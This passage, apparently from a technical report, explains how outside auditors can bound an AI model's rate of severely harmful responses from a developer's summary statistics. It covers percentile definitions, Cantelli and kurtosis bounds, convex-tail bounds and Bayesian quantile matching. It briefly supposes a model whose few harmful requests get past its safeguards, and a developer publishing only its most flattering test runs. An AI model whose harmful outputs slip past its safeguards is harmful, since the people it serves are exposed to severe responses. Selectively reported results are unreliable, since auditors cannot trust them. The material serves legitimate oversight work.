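Critics of the 59-run rule point out that it guarantees little. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 further sets of 59 runs to compare with an initial set whose maximum was about 45. Each new set has a 50% chance of a higher maximum than the previous set. The paper also stresses that passing the test does not rule out rare violations of a safety limit. An AI developer could run 59 tests, find every score below the harm threshold, and still have a model that causes severe harm in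 nearly one in 20 responses.

The maximum can also be far above the percentile it bounds. Pourmohamad and colleagues drew samples of 230 from a heavy-tailed distribution whose true 99th percentile is 10. At 90% confidence, 230 is the smallest sample for which Wilks's method works at this percentile. The maximum covered the true value 90% of the time but averaged 24.8. The bound from their own method averaged 17.1, with almost the same coverage. Their method repeatedly resamples the individual scores to tune the width of the bound, so a developer could use it, but an outsider with only the summary release could not.

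An auditor who finds the maximum too erratic can ask for the second-largest score instead. This score varies less, but it takes 93 tests instead of 59 to be 95% confident that it is at least as high as the 95th percentile.

### Software definitions

So far, the sample 99th percentile has been the 1,980th of 2,000 scores. With 50 tests, it would be the 49.5th score, which doesn't exist, and statistical packages handle this in different ways. *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages* (Hyndman and Fan, 1996) compared the nine common definitions and called for a single standard.

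NumPy, a numerical library for Python, supports all nine. Its default puts the percentile at position *q*(*n* − 1) + 1 in the sorted list. For the 99th percentile of 50 tests, this is position 49.51, so NumPy returns 49% of the second-largest score plus 51% of the largest.

Suppose the two largest of 50 severity scores are 4 and 12. NumPy's default method interpolates between them and gives a 99th percentile of 8.08, which is below the harm threshold of 10. Under another of the nine definitions, the percentile is the lowest score with at least 99% of the sample at or below it, which here is the maximum, 12. Two developers with identical test results could therefore publish figures on opposite sides of the threshold.

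For 2,000 tests, the default position is 1,980.01, so the result is almost exactly the 1,980th score. Most other definitions also place the percentile between the 1,980th and 1,981st scores. If the scores are exponential, those two scores differ by about 0.05 on average, which is small compared with a standard error of 0.22. The definition matters when only a few scores lie beyond the percentile.

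Luciano, Robert and Ryder (2023), in *Insufficient Gibbs Sampling*, note that the languages R and Julia and Excel's PERCENTILE function calculate percentiles by the same rule as NumPy. They warn that treating the results as true percentiles can bias an analysis when samples are small. The commercial package SAS has a different default, and SAS (2021) acknowledges that users are puzzled when different software gives different answers.

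Hyndman and Fan recommended a definition that is approximately median-unbiased, so its result is about as likely to be too high as too low. Twenty years later Hyndman wrote that no major software used it by default and that in this sense the paper was "a complete failure" (quoted in Peters 2018, *Adding quantile to the statistics module*, a message to a Python mailing list). An auditor should therefore not guess which definition a developer used. An auditor who knows the name of the function and the number of tests can work out which scores went into the percentile.

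### Ways to publish the uncertainty

A developer with the item-level data can publish a percentile's uncertainty in several formats, some of which let an outsider do more than others.

| Format | What an outsider can compute from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Approximate intervals at any confidence level; a combination with a prior | Assumes symmetric errors and needs an estimate of the density |
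| Order-statistic interval | An interval valid for any distribution; two more points on the distribution of scores | Unavailable for percentiles too extreme for the sample |
| Bootstrap interval | An approximate interval at the stated level | Often too narrow, and fails near the maximum |
| Credible interval | A probability statement under the developer's prior and model | The outsider cannot substitute a different prior |
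| Posterior draws | The probability of any claim about the quantities drawn | Any error in the developer's model carries over |

A standard error is compact and easy to combine with other evidence. When the prior for the true percentile is a normal distribution, Kallehauge shows that the updated estimate is an average of the prior mean and the published value, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose an auditor expects a 99th percentile of 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, based on results for similar models. If the developer publishes 4.61 with a standard error of 0.22, the updated estimate is 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The calculation assumes the prior is sound, so if the new model is unlike the earlier ones, the update will move the auditor's estimate in the wrong direction.

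To report an order-statistic interval, the developer usually needs to release only two more numbers, which an outsider can reuse. In the example, the 1,971st and 1,989th scores would show how steeply the distribution thins out around 4.61, which gives information about the density as well as the percentile. If the percentile is extreme enough, the formula gives a rank above the number of tests. This already happens at the 99.9th percentile with 2,000 tests, so that percentile has no two-sided 95% interval with a finite upper end.

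To use the bootstrap, the developer draws 2,000 scores at random from its own 2,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the percentile. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results to estimate the sampling error. An outsider cannot do this from a summary release, because the method needs every individual score. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be somewhat too narrow. When Höhle simulated nominal 95% intervals for the 80th percentile of 25 observations, the bootstrap interval covered the true value 92.0% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the order-statistic interval and 95.0% for a version of it that interpolates between neighbouring scores.

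For the maximum, the bootstrap does not work even in very large samples. No resample can contain a score above the original maximum, so in the fuller example no bootstrap maximum would exceed 7.9. A fresh set of 2,000 tests would do so about half the time. Most resamples simply reproduce the original figure. Each draw misses the largest score with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so the chance that a resample includes it is:

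$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \to 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

*CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the bootstrap is inconsistent here, meaning that its error does not disappear as the sample grows. A developer that reported a bootstrap interval for its maximum would give a false impression of precision. *Causal Effect Identification and Inference with Endogenous Exposures and a Light-tailed Error* (2024) notes that the bootstrap may also fail for percentiles so extreme that the expected number of observations beyond them stays constant as the sample grows. The 99.9th percentile of 2,000 tests is close to this case, since only two scores are expected above it.

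One remedy is to make each resample much smaller than the original sample, so that it usually leaves out the largest score. This is the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap, and *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) reports that it works for the maximum under certain conditions. The R package described in *moonboot* (2024) implements it. The developer still has to rescale the spread from *m* tests to *n*, and for a maximum the correct scaling factor depends on the shape of the tail.

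A credible interval is only as reliable as the model and prior behind it. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested a Bayesian method that assumes exponentially falling tails. Its nominal 90% bounds on the 99th percentile covered the true value only 69% of the time for one heavy-tailed distribution and 64% for another. An outsider who sees only an interval's endpoints cannot tell whether it has this problem. If the developer also publishes the prior and the model, another statistician can at least judge whether the assumed tail is plausible.

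Posterior draws are a list of perhaps several thousand simulated values from the developer's updated distribution. An outsider can calculate the probability that the true 99th percentile is above 5 by finding the share of draws above 5. If the developer states its prior, the outsider can also reweight the draws to reflect a different prior, as long as the two are not too different.

Ten thousand draws of the 99th percentile would show in detail how uncertain the 4.61 figure is, but not how often the model scores above 10. To estimate that rate, the auditor would need the developer to draw either the rate or all the parameters of the fitted distribution.

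## Bounding the tail without assuming its shape

With the basic version of the example release, the auditor cannot go straight to the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the developer has not said how many of the 2,000 scores were above 10. But the published figures limit what that number could be, so the auditor can work in two steps:

1. Find the largest hidden count that is consistent with every published figure.
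2. Treat that count as if the developer had reported it, and calculate its Clopper-Pearson bound.

For example, the 99th percentile allows at most 20 scores above 10, and the bound for that count is 1.45%.

This method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it requires the published figures to be accurate. The second step also requires independent tests that represent real use.

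### Why the bound is still valid

Putting a guess in place of an unknown count might seem to cost some confidence. It costs none, because the guess is never too low. Let *K* be the hidden count, *k*<sub>max</sub> the largest value consistent with the release, and *U*(*k*) the Clopper-Pearson bound for *k* harmful responses. *U* rises with *k*, so:

$$K \le k_{\max} \quad\Rightarrow\quad U(K) \le U(k_{\max})$$

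*U*(*K*) has the usual 95% guarantee, and *U*(*k*<sub>max</sub>) is never lower, so it has the same guarantee.

*On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (Mottet and Lam, 2017) proves a similar result for constraints that are themselves estimates. If there is a 95% probability that the true distribution satisfies all the constraints, the worst case among distributions that satisfy them is a valid 95% bound. In the hidden-count method, the constraints are facts about tests the developer has already run, so only the second step can go wrong by chance.

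The bound remains valid even if a developer looks at its results and then publishes only the most flattering statistics, which can only make *k*<sub>max</sub> larger and the bound looser. But running several sets of tests and publishing only the best one can invalidate the bound, because the 95% guarantee does not cover a set chosen for its results.

### The mean and the standard deviation

Suppose the developer had published only the mean, 1.00. The 2,000 scores then add up to 2,000, and since no score is negative, at most 200 of them can be 10 or higher. By Markov's inequality, the share of non-negative scores at or above *t* is at most the mean divided by *t*. The bound for 200 harmful responses in 2,000 is 11.2%. If scores could be negative, low scores could offset any number of high ones, and the mean would set no useful limit.

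The standard deviation lowers the count considerably. Suppose *k* scores are at 10, which is 9 above the mean. The remaining *n* − *k* scores must lie below the mean by a total of 9*k*, and they add least to the spread if they are all equal. The squared deviations then add up to at least:

$$81k + \frac{(9k)^2}{n-k} = \frac{81\,k\,n}{n-k}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.00, this total cannot be more than *n*, so *k* is at most *n*/82. For 2,000 tests that is 24.4, so the hidden count is at most 24 and the upper bound on the rate is about 1.7%. This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. In general, the share of scores at least *t* standard deviations above the mean is no more than:

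$$\frac{1}{1+t^2}$$

Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, note that critics of Chebyshev's inequality consider its worst case pathological. In the example, the worst case has 24 scores at 10 and the other 1,976 at about 0.89. No real evaluation would produce such results, but an auditor who has only the mean and standard deviation cannot rule them out until the developer publishes a percentile.

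Roos and colleagues also derive bounds from the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. They prefer it to the standard deviation partly because outliers affect it less, but that makes it less useful to an auditor looking for outliers. If the developer published a mean absolute deviation of 0.74 (about right for exponential scores) instead of the standard deviation, the distances would add up to 1,480. Half of that, 740, would come from scores above the mean. Each severe score is at least 9 above the mean, so up to 82 of them would be possible instead of 24.

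### A general recipe

All of these inequalities come from one recipe. The auditor looks for a function *g* that is never negative for any possible score, is at least 1 for every score above 10, and has an average that can be calculated from the release. Each severe score then adds at least 1 to the sum of *g*, and no other score subtracts anything, so:

$$\frac{K}{n} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)$$

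For Markov's inequality, *g*(*x*) is *x*/10, which has an average of 0.1. For Cantelli's, it is a parabola that equals 0 at a score of 0.89 and 1 at a score of 10:

$$g(x) = \left(\frac{x-0.889}{9.111}\right)^2$$

Its average is 1/82. Finding the function with the lowest average is the dual of finding the worst set of scores. Roos and colleagues use this to prove that their bounds cannot be improved. They construct a function and a distribution that give the same answer, so no better bound or worse case is possible. The worst-case scores always lie where the function just touches 0 or 1, as they do here at 0.89 and 10.

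### Using all the figures together

The basic version of the release contains a mean, a standard deviation and three percentiles. The 99th percentile alone limits the hidden count to 20. To find out whether the other figures lower that limit, the auditor can set 20 scores to 10 and try to arrange the remaining 1,980 so that the full set matches all the released figures.

The standard deviation is the hard figure to match. It requires the squared deviations from the mean to add up to 2,000, and 20 scores of 10 account for 1,620 of that. The squares of the scores must add up to 2,000 × (1.00² + 1.00²) = 4,000. The auditor therefore looks for the arrangement with the smallest sum of squares that has a mean of 1.00 and the right percentiles. In that arrangement, each score is as close to a common level as its place in the sorted list allows.

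| Position in the sorted list | Range fixed by the percentiles | Best placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0 to 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,001 to 1,799 | 0.69 to 2.30 | 0.87 |
| 1,800 to 1,979 | 2.30 to 4.61 | 2.30 |
| 1,980 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 1,981 to 2,000 | 4.61 or higher | 10 |

The squares in this arrangement add up to about 4,048, which is too large. The standard deviation would be at least 1.012, which the developer would have published as 1.01. Twenty severe scores are therefore impossible, even if every published figure is off by as much as rounding allows.

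With 19 scores at 10 and one at 4.61, the smallest possible sum is about 3,978. The auditor can reach 4,000 by spreading out some of the lower scores, so the hidden count can be as high as 19. The upper bound on the rate is 1.39%.

Four more statistics have lowered the count given by the 99th percentile by only one. An auditor with a longer list of statistics can use an optimisation program to follow the same steps: fix a trial count, look for a set of scores that matches the released statistics, and lower the count until such a set exists.

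### Adding a kurtosis

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential one. The fourth power makes it very sensitive to outliers, so it is a good statistic for putting an upper bound on the hidden count.

Suppose the developer also publishes a sample kurtosis of 9. The fourth powers of the standardized scores then add up to 9 × 2,000 = 18,000. A score above 10 is more than 9 standard deviations from the mean and contributes more than 9<sup>4</sup> = 6,561 to that total, so the hidden count is at most 2. The bound on the rate falls to 0.31%. Two severe scores are also compatible with the published percentiles, so combining all the figures does not lower this limit further.

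The auditor should check which kurtosis the developer calculated. Many statistical packages report "excess" kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. If the published 9 were excess kurtosis, the ordinary kurtosis would be 12 and three severe scores would be possible.

Dividing the kurtosis by *t*<sup>4</sup>, as in this calculation, is not the tightest way to use it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, work out how large the share of values at least *t* standard deviations above the mean can be when the kurtosis is at most κ. They leave the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the distribution free. For high thresholds, the answer is:

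$$\frac{\kappa-1}{(t^2-1)^2+\kappa-1}$$

With *t* and κ both equal to 9, this is 8/6,408, or 0.125%, compared with 0.137% from the simpler calculation. For 2,000 tests, the limits are 2.5 and 2.7 severe scores, so under either calculation at most 2 scores can be severe.

The proof follows the recipe above. If *z* is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the function for the example is:

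$$g = \left(\frac{z^2-0.9}{80.1}\right)^2$$

The function *g* is never negative, and it is above 1 when *z* is above 9. When expanded, it contains only a constant and multiples of *z*² and *z*<sup>4</sup>. The averages of *z*² and *z*<sup>4</sup> are 1 and 9, so the average of *g* is (9 − 1.8 + 0.81)/80.1², which is 0.125% again. The matching worst case has 0.125% of scores at 10 and the rest divided almost equally between 0.05 and 1.95. None of these scores is negative, so knowing that severity scores start at zero does not improve the bound.

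The formula applies only above a certain threshold. For moderate thresholds, Li and colleagues show that knowing the kurtosis does not tighten the bound from Cantelli's inequality, because Cantelli's worst case already has a low enough kurtosis. When κ is 9, this range runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or scores of about 1.3 to 4.1 in the example. An auditor who set the harm threshold at 4 would therefore get the same bound with or without the kurtosis.

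Further into the tail, knowing the kurtosis tightens the bound considerably. With a kurtosis of 3, the worst-case 99th percentile is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 9.95 under Cantelli's inequality. Knowing the skewness can also help. With the same kurtosis, at most 2/11 of a distribution can lie two or more standard deviations above its mean, or at most 2/19 if the skewness is known to be zero.

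Li and colleagues found these results through an AI-guided search and used a separate program to check the proofs in exact arithmetic. They have fully proved their formula for high thresholds, but have not proved that their description covers every case close to the mean.

### How bad the worst test could have been

The same statistics also limit how high any one of the tested scores could be. *How big should a Stress Shock be?* (2019) discusses an example by the economist Paul Samuelson in which one of *N* observations lies √(*N* − 1) standard deviations from the mean, the greatest distance possible. So no score in the example release was higher than about 45.7. The percentiles require some of the spread to come from other scores, which lowers the limit to about 38.

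A kurtosis of 9 would lower it to 12.3. This comes from solving the formula of Li and colleagues for *t*, with the share set to one test in 2,000:

$$t = \sqrt{1+\sqrt{(\kappa-1)(n-1)}} \approx 11.3$$

An auditor could therefore learn from the kurtosis that none of the developer's test responses scored 40, even though the developer had not published the maximum. But these limits apply only to the 2,000 tested responses, so the public could still receive a response that scores 40 or 4,000.

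### Sample statistics are not true values

Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but it requires the distribution's true mean and standard deviation. The published figures describe only a sample of the model's scores, so inserting them into the inequality does not give a valid upper bound on the model's true rate of scores above 10. The result would be 1/82, or 1.2%, whereas the hidden-count method gives 1.7% from the same two figures.

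The error is easiest to see with the kurtosis. If the sample kurtosis of 9 were the true one, the rate could not be above 0.125%. But even if the developer published all 2,000 test results and none was harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.15%. An incomplete description of the tests cannot justify a stronger claim than a full set of harmless results would. A model with a true rate of 0.14% would produce two or fewer severe scores about 47% of the time, so a sample kurtosis of 9 does not justify ruling out that rate.

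The gap can be enormous when severity has no natural limit. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's responses scores a million, and that the others look like those in the example. The true mean is about 101 and the true standard deviation about 10,000. But a set of 2,000 tests has an 82% chance of including no extreme responses, in which case the published mean and standard deviation will both be close to 1.

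*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) warns that substituting estimates into Chebyshev's inequality can give unreliable results. The paper builds on an inequality that Saw and colleagues published in 1984, which uses only the sample mean and standard deviation to bound the probability that the next observation falls far from that mean. This is a legitimate use of the two statistics, but the probability is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so it is not a 95% bound on the rate for this particular model.

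The auditor also cannot solve the problem by first putting a confidence bound on the true standard deviation. How much a sample variance differs from the true variance depends on the true kurtosis, which is why *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) uses the kurtosis. The auditor would have to assume a value for it, and the sample kurtosis is even less reliable than the sample variance when rare scores are extreme.

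The hidden-count method avoids all this by applying the inequalities only to the 2,000 scores, for which the published mean, standard deviation and kurtosis are the true values. The result is a whole number of tests. The auditor then uses that number to make an inference about the model, with a binomial calculation that works however extreme the severe scores are.

### Assuming only that the tail has no bumps

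An auditor willing to make a weak assumption about the tail's shape may do better. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume that the density of scores is convex beyond some threshold *a*, meaning that the curve falls more and more gently as scores rise. The normal, exponential, lognormal, Pareto and other common distributions all have convex tails, so the auditor does not have to choose between them.

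The method needs three inputs, measured at the threshold: the share of responses above it (β), the density there (η), and how steeply the density is falling (ν). Among the convex tails that match these inputs, it finds the one that gives the highest probability to the event the auditor is worried about. For events such as exceeding a higher threshold, this worst-case density consists of at most two straight lines. Either the density reaches zero at a finite score, or the last line can become ever longer and flatter, so that some of the probability moves off towards infinity.

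The second form applies to scores above 10. If the example's scores are exponential, then β, η and ν at a score of 4.61 are all about 0.01. The density starts at 0.01 and can fall by at most 0.01 per unit of severity, so it cannot reach zero before 5.61. The triangle under that line contains 0.5% of all responses, and these must have scores between 4.61 and 5.61. The other 0.5% can go into a thin strip that extends as far as the auditor likes, with nearly all of it above 10. The worst-case rate is therefore:

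$$\beta-\frac{\eta^2}{2\nu} = 0.01-0.005 = 0.5\%$$

If the distribution were exponential, the rate would be 0.0045%, about 110 times lower than the 0.5% bound. The bound is also calculated as if the auditor knew all three inputs exactly. In practice, each input would need a confidence interval, which would raise the bound.

A summary release usually provides only one of the three. The 99th percentile gives a confidence interval for β, but the auditor needs individual scores to estimate the density and its slope. Without those estimates, assuming convexity does not tighten the bound, which goes back to 1.45% because all of β could lie in the thin strip.

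Knowing the upper end of the scale would tighten the bound. Mottet and Lam show that if we assume only that the density does not increase beyond *a*, the worst case spreads the probability evenly from *a* to the top of the range. If severity scores could not exceed 20, at most 10/15.39 of the responses above 4.61 would score above 10, and the 95% bound would fall from 1.45% to 0.94%. The developer would only have to publish its scoring scale.

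#### Comparison with a fitted tail

Lam and Mottet use item-level data to compare their bounds with the usual approach of fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (a standard parametric model for tails) to the highest observations. They drew 200 values from a lognormal distribution and tried to bound the probability of a value between 4 and 5, where the sample had none. The true probability was 0.21%, but the upper end of the fitted model's 95% interval was only 0.11%. Their own bound was 0.88%, or 0.32% when they used the true values of the three inputs.

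They then repeated the experiment with 100 new samples and with ranges further out in the tail.

| Range | True probability | Average worst-case bound | Worst-case bound covers truth | Average bound from fitted tail | Fitted tail covers truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.21% | 1.03% | 94% | 0.39% | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.012% | 0.43% | 100% | 0.055% | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00035% | 0.23% | 100% | 0.010% | 37% |

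The fitted tail gave bounds that were closer to the truth on average, but they were too low in a large share of samples. The worst-case bounds were almost always valid, but those on the probability of a value between 9 and 10 averaged more than 600 times the true probability. Lam and Mottet found a similar trade-off in data on 2,156 Danish fires, only seven of which caused losses above 50 million kroner. For an insurance contract covering the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million, the upper limit on the expected payout was 1.99 million kroner per fire with their worst-case method and 0.23 million with the fitted tail. They recommend the fitted tail to people who need only the order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound to those who want a guarantee.

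An auditor of severe harm belongs in the second group, but the guarantee depends on convexity. Lam and Mottet call this a natural assumption because every common distribution satisfies it. That reason is weaker for a language model, which may refuse nearly all harmful requests and comply fully with the few that get past its safeguards. Its scores could then form a second cluster far above the rest, which convexity rules out. A plot of the scores would not show this cluster if none of the tests reached it.

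### What each statistic is worth

The basic version of the release gives a bound of 1.39%. The fuller version includes the maximum, 7.9, which reduces the hidden count to zero and the bound to 0.15%. Publishing the maximum would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the bound, and only more tests could reduce the rest. The auditor cannot know in advance how much of the bound comes from withheld data and how much from limited testing. If the developer had been hiding 19 severe scores, full disclosure would leave the bound at 1.39%.

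The bounds below are for scores above 10 in 2,000 tests. The mean absolute deviation and the kurtosis are hypothetical additions to the release.

| Published along with the number of tests | Largest hidden count | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 200 | 11.2% |
| Mean and mean absolute deviation (0.74) | 82 | 4.9% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 24 | 1.7% |
| 99th percentile | 20 | 1.45% |
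| Mean, standard deviation and all three percentiles | 19 | 1.39% |
| Mean, standard deviation and kurtosis (9) | 2 | 0.31% |
| Maximum (7.9) | 0 | 0.15% |

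## Reconstructing the score distribution from released percentiles

An auditor who assumes a shape for the distribution can estimate the hidden count as well as bound it. They can work out which distributions of that shape could plausibly have produced the percentiles 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and calculate from each one how often a response would score above 10.

### Bayesian quantile matching

Nirwan and Bertschinger developed a method for estimating a distribution from its percentiles. They intended it for data from bodies such as Eurostat, which protect people's privacy by publishing percentiles instead of individual records. To use it, an auditor chooses a family of distributions, meaning a formula with one or more adjustable parameters, θ, and then chooses a prior for θ. The auditor also needs the likelihood, the probability density that the family gives to the released figures for each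 value of θ.

The beta distribution used earlier gives this density for one percentile. Three separate beta densities cannot simply be multiplied together, because percentiles from the same sample are not independent. A sample with an unusually high median will tend to have a high 90th percentile too. The joint density takes this into account by sorting the tests into groups. If *F* is the share of responses at or below a score and *f* is the density there, the likelihood for the example release is:

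$$L(\theta) = c\,F(0.69)^{999}\,[F(2.30)-F(0.69)]^{799}\,[F(4.61)-F(2.30)]^{179}\,[1-F(4.61)]^{20}\,f(0.69)\,f(2.30)\,f(4.61)$$

| Factor | Tests it accounts for |
|---|---|
| *F*(0.69)<sup>999</sup> | the 999 scores below the median |
| [*F*(2.30) − *F*(0.69)]<sup>799</sup> | the 799 scores between the median and the 90th percentile |
| [*F*(4.61) − *F*(2.30)]<sup>179</sup> | the 179 scores between the 90th and 99th percentiles |
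| [1 − *F*(4.61)]<sup>20</sup> | the 20 scores above the 99th percentile |
| *f*(0.69) *f*(2.30) *f*(4.61) | the three scores at the percentiles themselves |

These add up to 2,000. The constant *c* is the number of ways to divide the tests among the groups. It does not depend on θ, so it does not affect the result. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the updated distribution of θ. For families with several parameters, a computer has to approximate this distribution by drawing random values from it. Nirwan and Bertschinger provide software that does this almost instantly when there are only a few percentiles.

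Suppose the auditor chooses the exponential family, in which *F*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*x*</sup> and the mean score is 1/λ. With a broad prior, the updated distribution of λ is approximately normal, with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.024. If the auditor had all 2,000 scores, the standard deviation would be only slightly smaller, at 0.022. So if the scores really are exponential, the developer has withheld little information about λ.

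### Comparison with least squares

The common method that Nirwan and Bertschinger criticise, which treats all percentiles as equally noisy, fits the cumulative curve by least squares. The analyst picks the θ that minimises the squared gaps between the stated shares and the fitted ones:

$$\sum_m \left(q_m - F_\theta(x_m)\right)^2$$

A fitted curve that puts 50.9% of responses below 0.69, instead of 50%, is off by 0.9 percentage points, which is less than one standard error for the median of 2,000 tests. A curve that puts 99.9% of responses below 4.61, instead of 99%, is also off by 0.9 points, but it implies that only two of the 2,000 scores should be above 4.61, when 20 were. If that curve were right, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion. Least squares penalises the two curves equally, while the joint density almost rules out the second.

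Nirwan and Bertschinger compared the methods on simulated scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. They kept 10 percentiles from 200 scores in one test and 100 percentiles from 500 scores in another, evenly spaced from the 5th to the 95th. Least squares, treated as a statistical model with normal errors of constant size, understated the uncertainty about the mean and gave almost no probability to its true value. The joint density gave a wider distribution that included the true mean. They present these tests as illustrations and do not report how often each method's intervals contain the true value over many samples.

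Correlation between percentiles probably explains much of this overconfidence. With 100 percentiles between the 5th and the 95th, neighbours near the middle are less than one percentage point apart, and their sampling errors have a correlation of about 0.98. Least squares treats these errors as independent. It also does not directly use the number of tests, so the same percentiles would give the same fit and the same apparent precision whether they came from 200 tests or 200,000.

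*Bayes Calculations From Quantile Implied Likelihood* (Karabatsos and Leisen, 2019) corrects for both problems with a large-sample approximation. It treats the percentiles as jointly normal, with covariances that depend on the number of tests, and uses this distribution to measure how far the released values are from the fitted ones. The approximation is useful when *F* and *f* are too hard to calculate exactly, but it is less reliable when few scores lie beyond a percentile. In simulations in *Nonparametric hierarchical Bayesian quantiles* (Bornn, Shephard and Solgi, 2016), normal-approximation intervals from 40 observations covered the true median 94.5% of the time but the true 90th percentile only 81% of the time.

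Neither method can correct for a poorly chosen family of distributions. Nirwan and Bertschinger fitted a normal distribution to 20 percentiles of 200 draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Least squares fitted the centre well but the tails poorly. Using the joint density gave a wider normal distribution that covered some of the extreme values but fitted the centre less well. An auditor can catch an error like this by plotting the fitted curve against the released percentiles, because the mismatch appears within the range they cover.

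### Simulating the missing scores

Luciano and colleagues instead reach the same updated distribution by simulating complete sets of scores that reproduce the release exactly. Their method is a Gibbs sampler, which draws each group of unknowns in turn while holding the others fixed. For the example release, it would work as follows.

1. Construct any set of 2,000 scores with the released percentiles.
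2. Treat those scores as real data and draw a value of θ from the distribution they imply.
3. Given that θ, redraw the scores that determine the released percentiles, keeping the percentiles unchanged.
4. Redraw all the other scores from the family, keeping the right number in each interval between percentiles.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat many thousands of times.

After an initial period that the auditor discards, the values of θ follow the distribution that quantile matching describes. The auditor can also use the simulated scores to estimate the hidden count. If the family is exponential, each simulated set has 20 scores above 4.61, and about 9% of the sets have at least one score above 10. Given that family, the auditor would therefore conclude that the probability of a hidden count of zero is about 91%.

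Step 3 also handles interpolated percentiles. NumPy's default rule sets the median of 2,000 scores to the average of the 1,000th and 1,001st. The sampler proposes a small change to the 1,000th score, adjusts the 1,001st to keep the average at 0.69, and accepts or rejects the pair based on its probability under the family. An auditor who knows that the developer used a different percentile definition can change the weights in the average.

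The sampler can also handle other summaries, including the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Luciano and colleagues tested it on 1,000 normal scores, given only the median and this deviation. The result was nearly the same as applying the standard formula for complete data with fewer scores, about 64% of the actual number for the mean and 37% for the variance. They also compared the sampler with approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates many data sets and keeps those whose summaries are close to the published ones. With equal computing time on 1,000 Cauchy scores, the sampler's results were much more tightly concentrated around the true parameters.

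A test on real data used household incomes in Contes, a French commune with 2,899 households, for which the statistics agency publishes 11 percentiles. The test fitted a three-parameter Weibull distribution to them. Two percentiles were too few to determine the parameters, three were enough, and all 11 gave more precise estimates.

Luciano and colleagues' sampler assumes that scores are continuous, so integer scores, such as those on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4, would need a different one. *Modeling Latent Underdispersion with Discrete Order Statistics* (2025) develops a similar approach for discrete data, which also fills in the unobserved values behind a published order statistic.

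#### Comparing families

The simulated scores also help an auditor choose between families. A Bayes factor is the probability of the released figures under one family, averaged over that family's prior, divided by the same quantity for another family. Luciano and colleagues estimate it by combining simulated data sets from both families.

How useful the answer is depends on which statistics the developer published. In one test, they compared a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both had a variance of 1 and the same centre, so the mean, variance and median were not enough to distinguish them. With the median absolute deviation, the probability of the correct family approached 1 as the number of observations grew. They warn that the estimate becomes unstable for large data sets, because the algorithm must simulate every missing score.

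For the incomes in Contes, the log Bayes factor was 26 in favour of a gamma distribution over a lognormal one, which is overwhelming support. But the highest published percentile was the 90th, so the comparison could not show which distribution better described the richest tenth of households.

Distributions that fit the same percentiles almost equally well can give different estimates of the tail. Nirwan and Bertschinger fitted seven families of distributions to the quartiles of annual salaries in eight European countries. For Luxembourg, the lognormal and inverse gamma families fitted almost equally well, with average log-likelihoods of 9.3 and 9.1. The lognormal fit gives a 99th percentile of about 115,700, with a 90% interval from about 112,900 to 118,700. An inverse gamma distribution matched to the same quartiles gives roughly 150,000. The interval does not reflect this difference because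 it assumes that the lognormal family is correct. Nirwan and Bertschinger did not check their estimates against actual top salaries, and they caution that three quartiles may not be enough to identify one distribution.

### Rounded figures

The developer rounded the 99th percentile to 4.61, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 4.605 to 4.615. Stan's *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis*, a chapter in the manual of a programming language for Bayesian statistics, explains how to allow for this. In its example, someone weighs an object to the nearest pound, so a reading of 10 means any weight from 9.5 to 10.5. The correct likelihood is the total probability of that range, which is the integral of the density over it. For the three percentiles, the auditor integrates the joint density over all three ranges:

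$$\int_{0.685}^{0.695}\int_{2.295}^{2.305}\int_{4.605}^{4.615} L(\theta;\,x_1,x_2,x_3)\;dx_3\,dx_2\,dx_1$$

In the Gibbs sampler, the auditor can instead treat each unrounded percentile as another unknown and redraw it within its range.

For the example release, integrating over the rounding ranges makes almost no difference. The density hardly changes within such narrow ranges, so the integral is nearly equal to the density multiplied by their widths, which are the same for every θ. Rounding to one decimal place would matter more, especially for the median. A published 0.7 could then be off by up to 0.05, more than twice the median's standard error of 0.02, so an auditor who treated it as exact would claim more precision than the release supports. The same rounding would matter little for the 99th percentile, which has a standard error of 0.22.

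### Why the percentiles cannot identify the tail

However carefully the auditor fits the percentiles, they contain no information about how the scores above the highest one are distributed. To see why, split the distribution at 4.61. Let β be the share of responses above that score, and let *S*(*x*) be the share of those responses that score above *x*. The chance of a score above any *x* beyond 4.61 is then:

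$$P(X > x) = \beta\,S(x)$$

*S* can be any curve that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. φ stands for everything else about the distribution: the shape below 4.61, the density at 4.61, and β. The proof has three steps.

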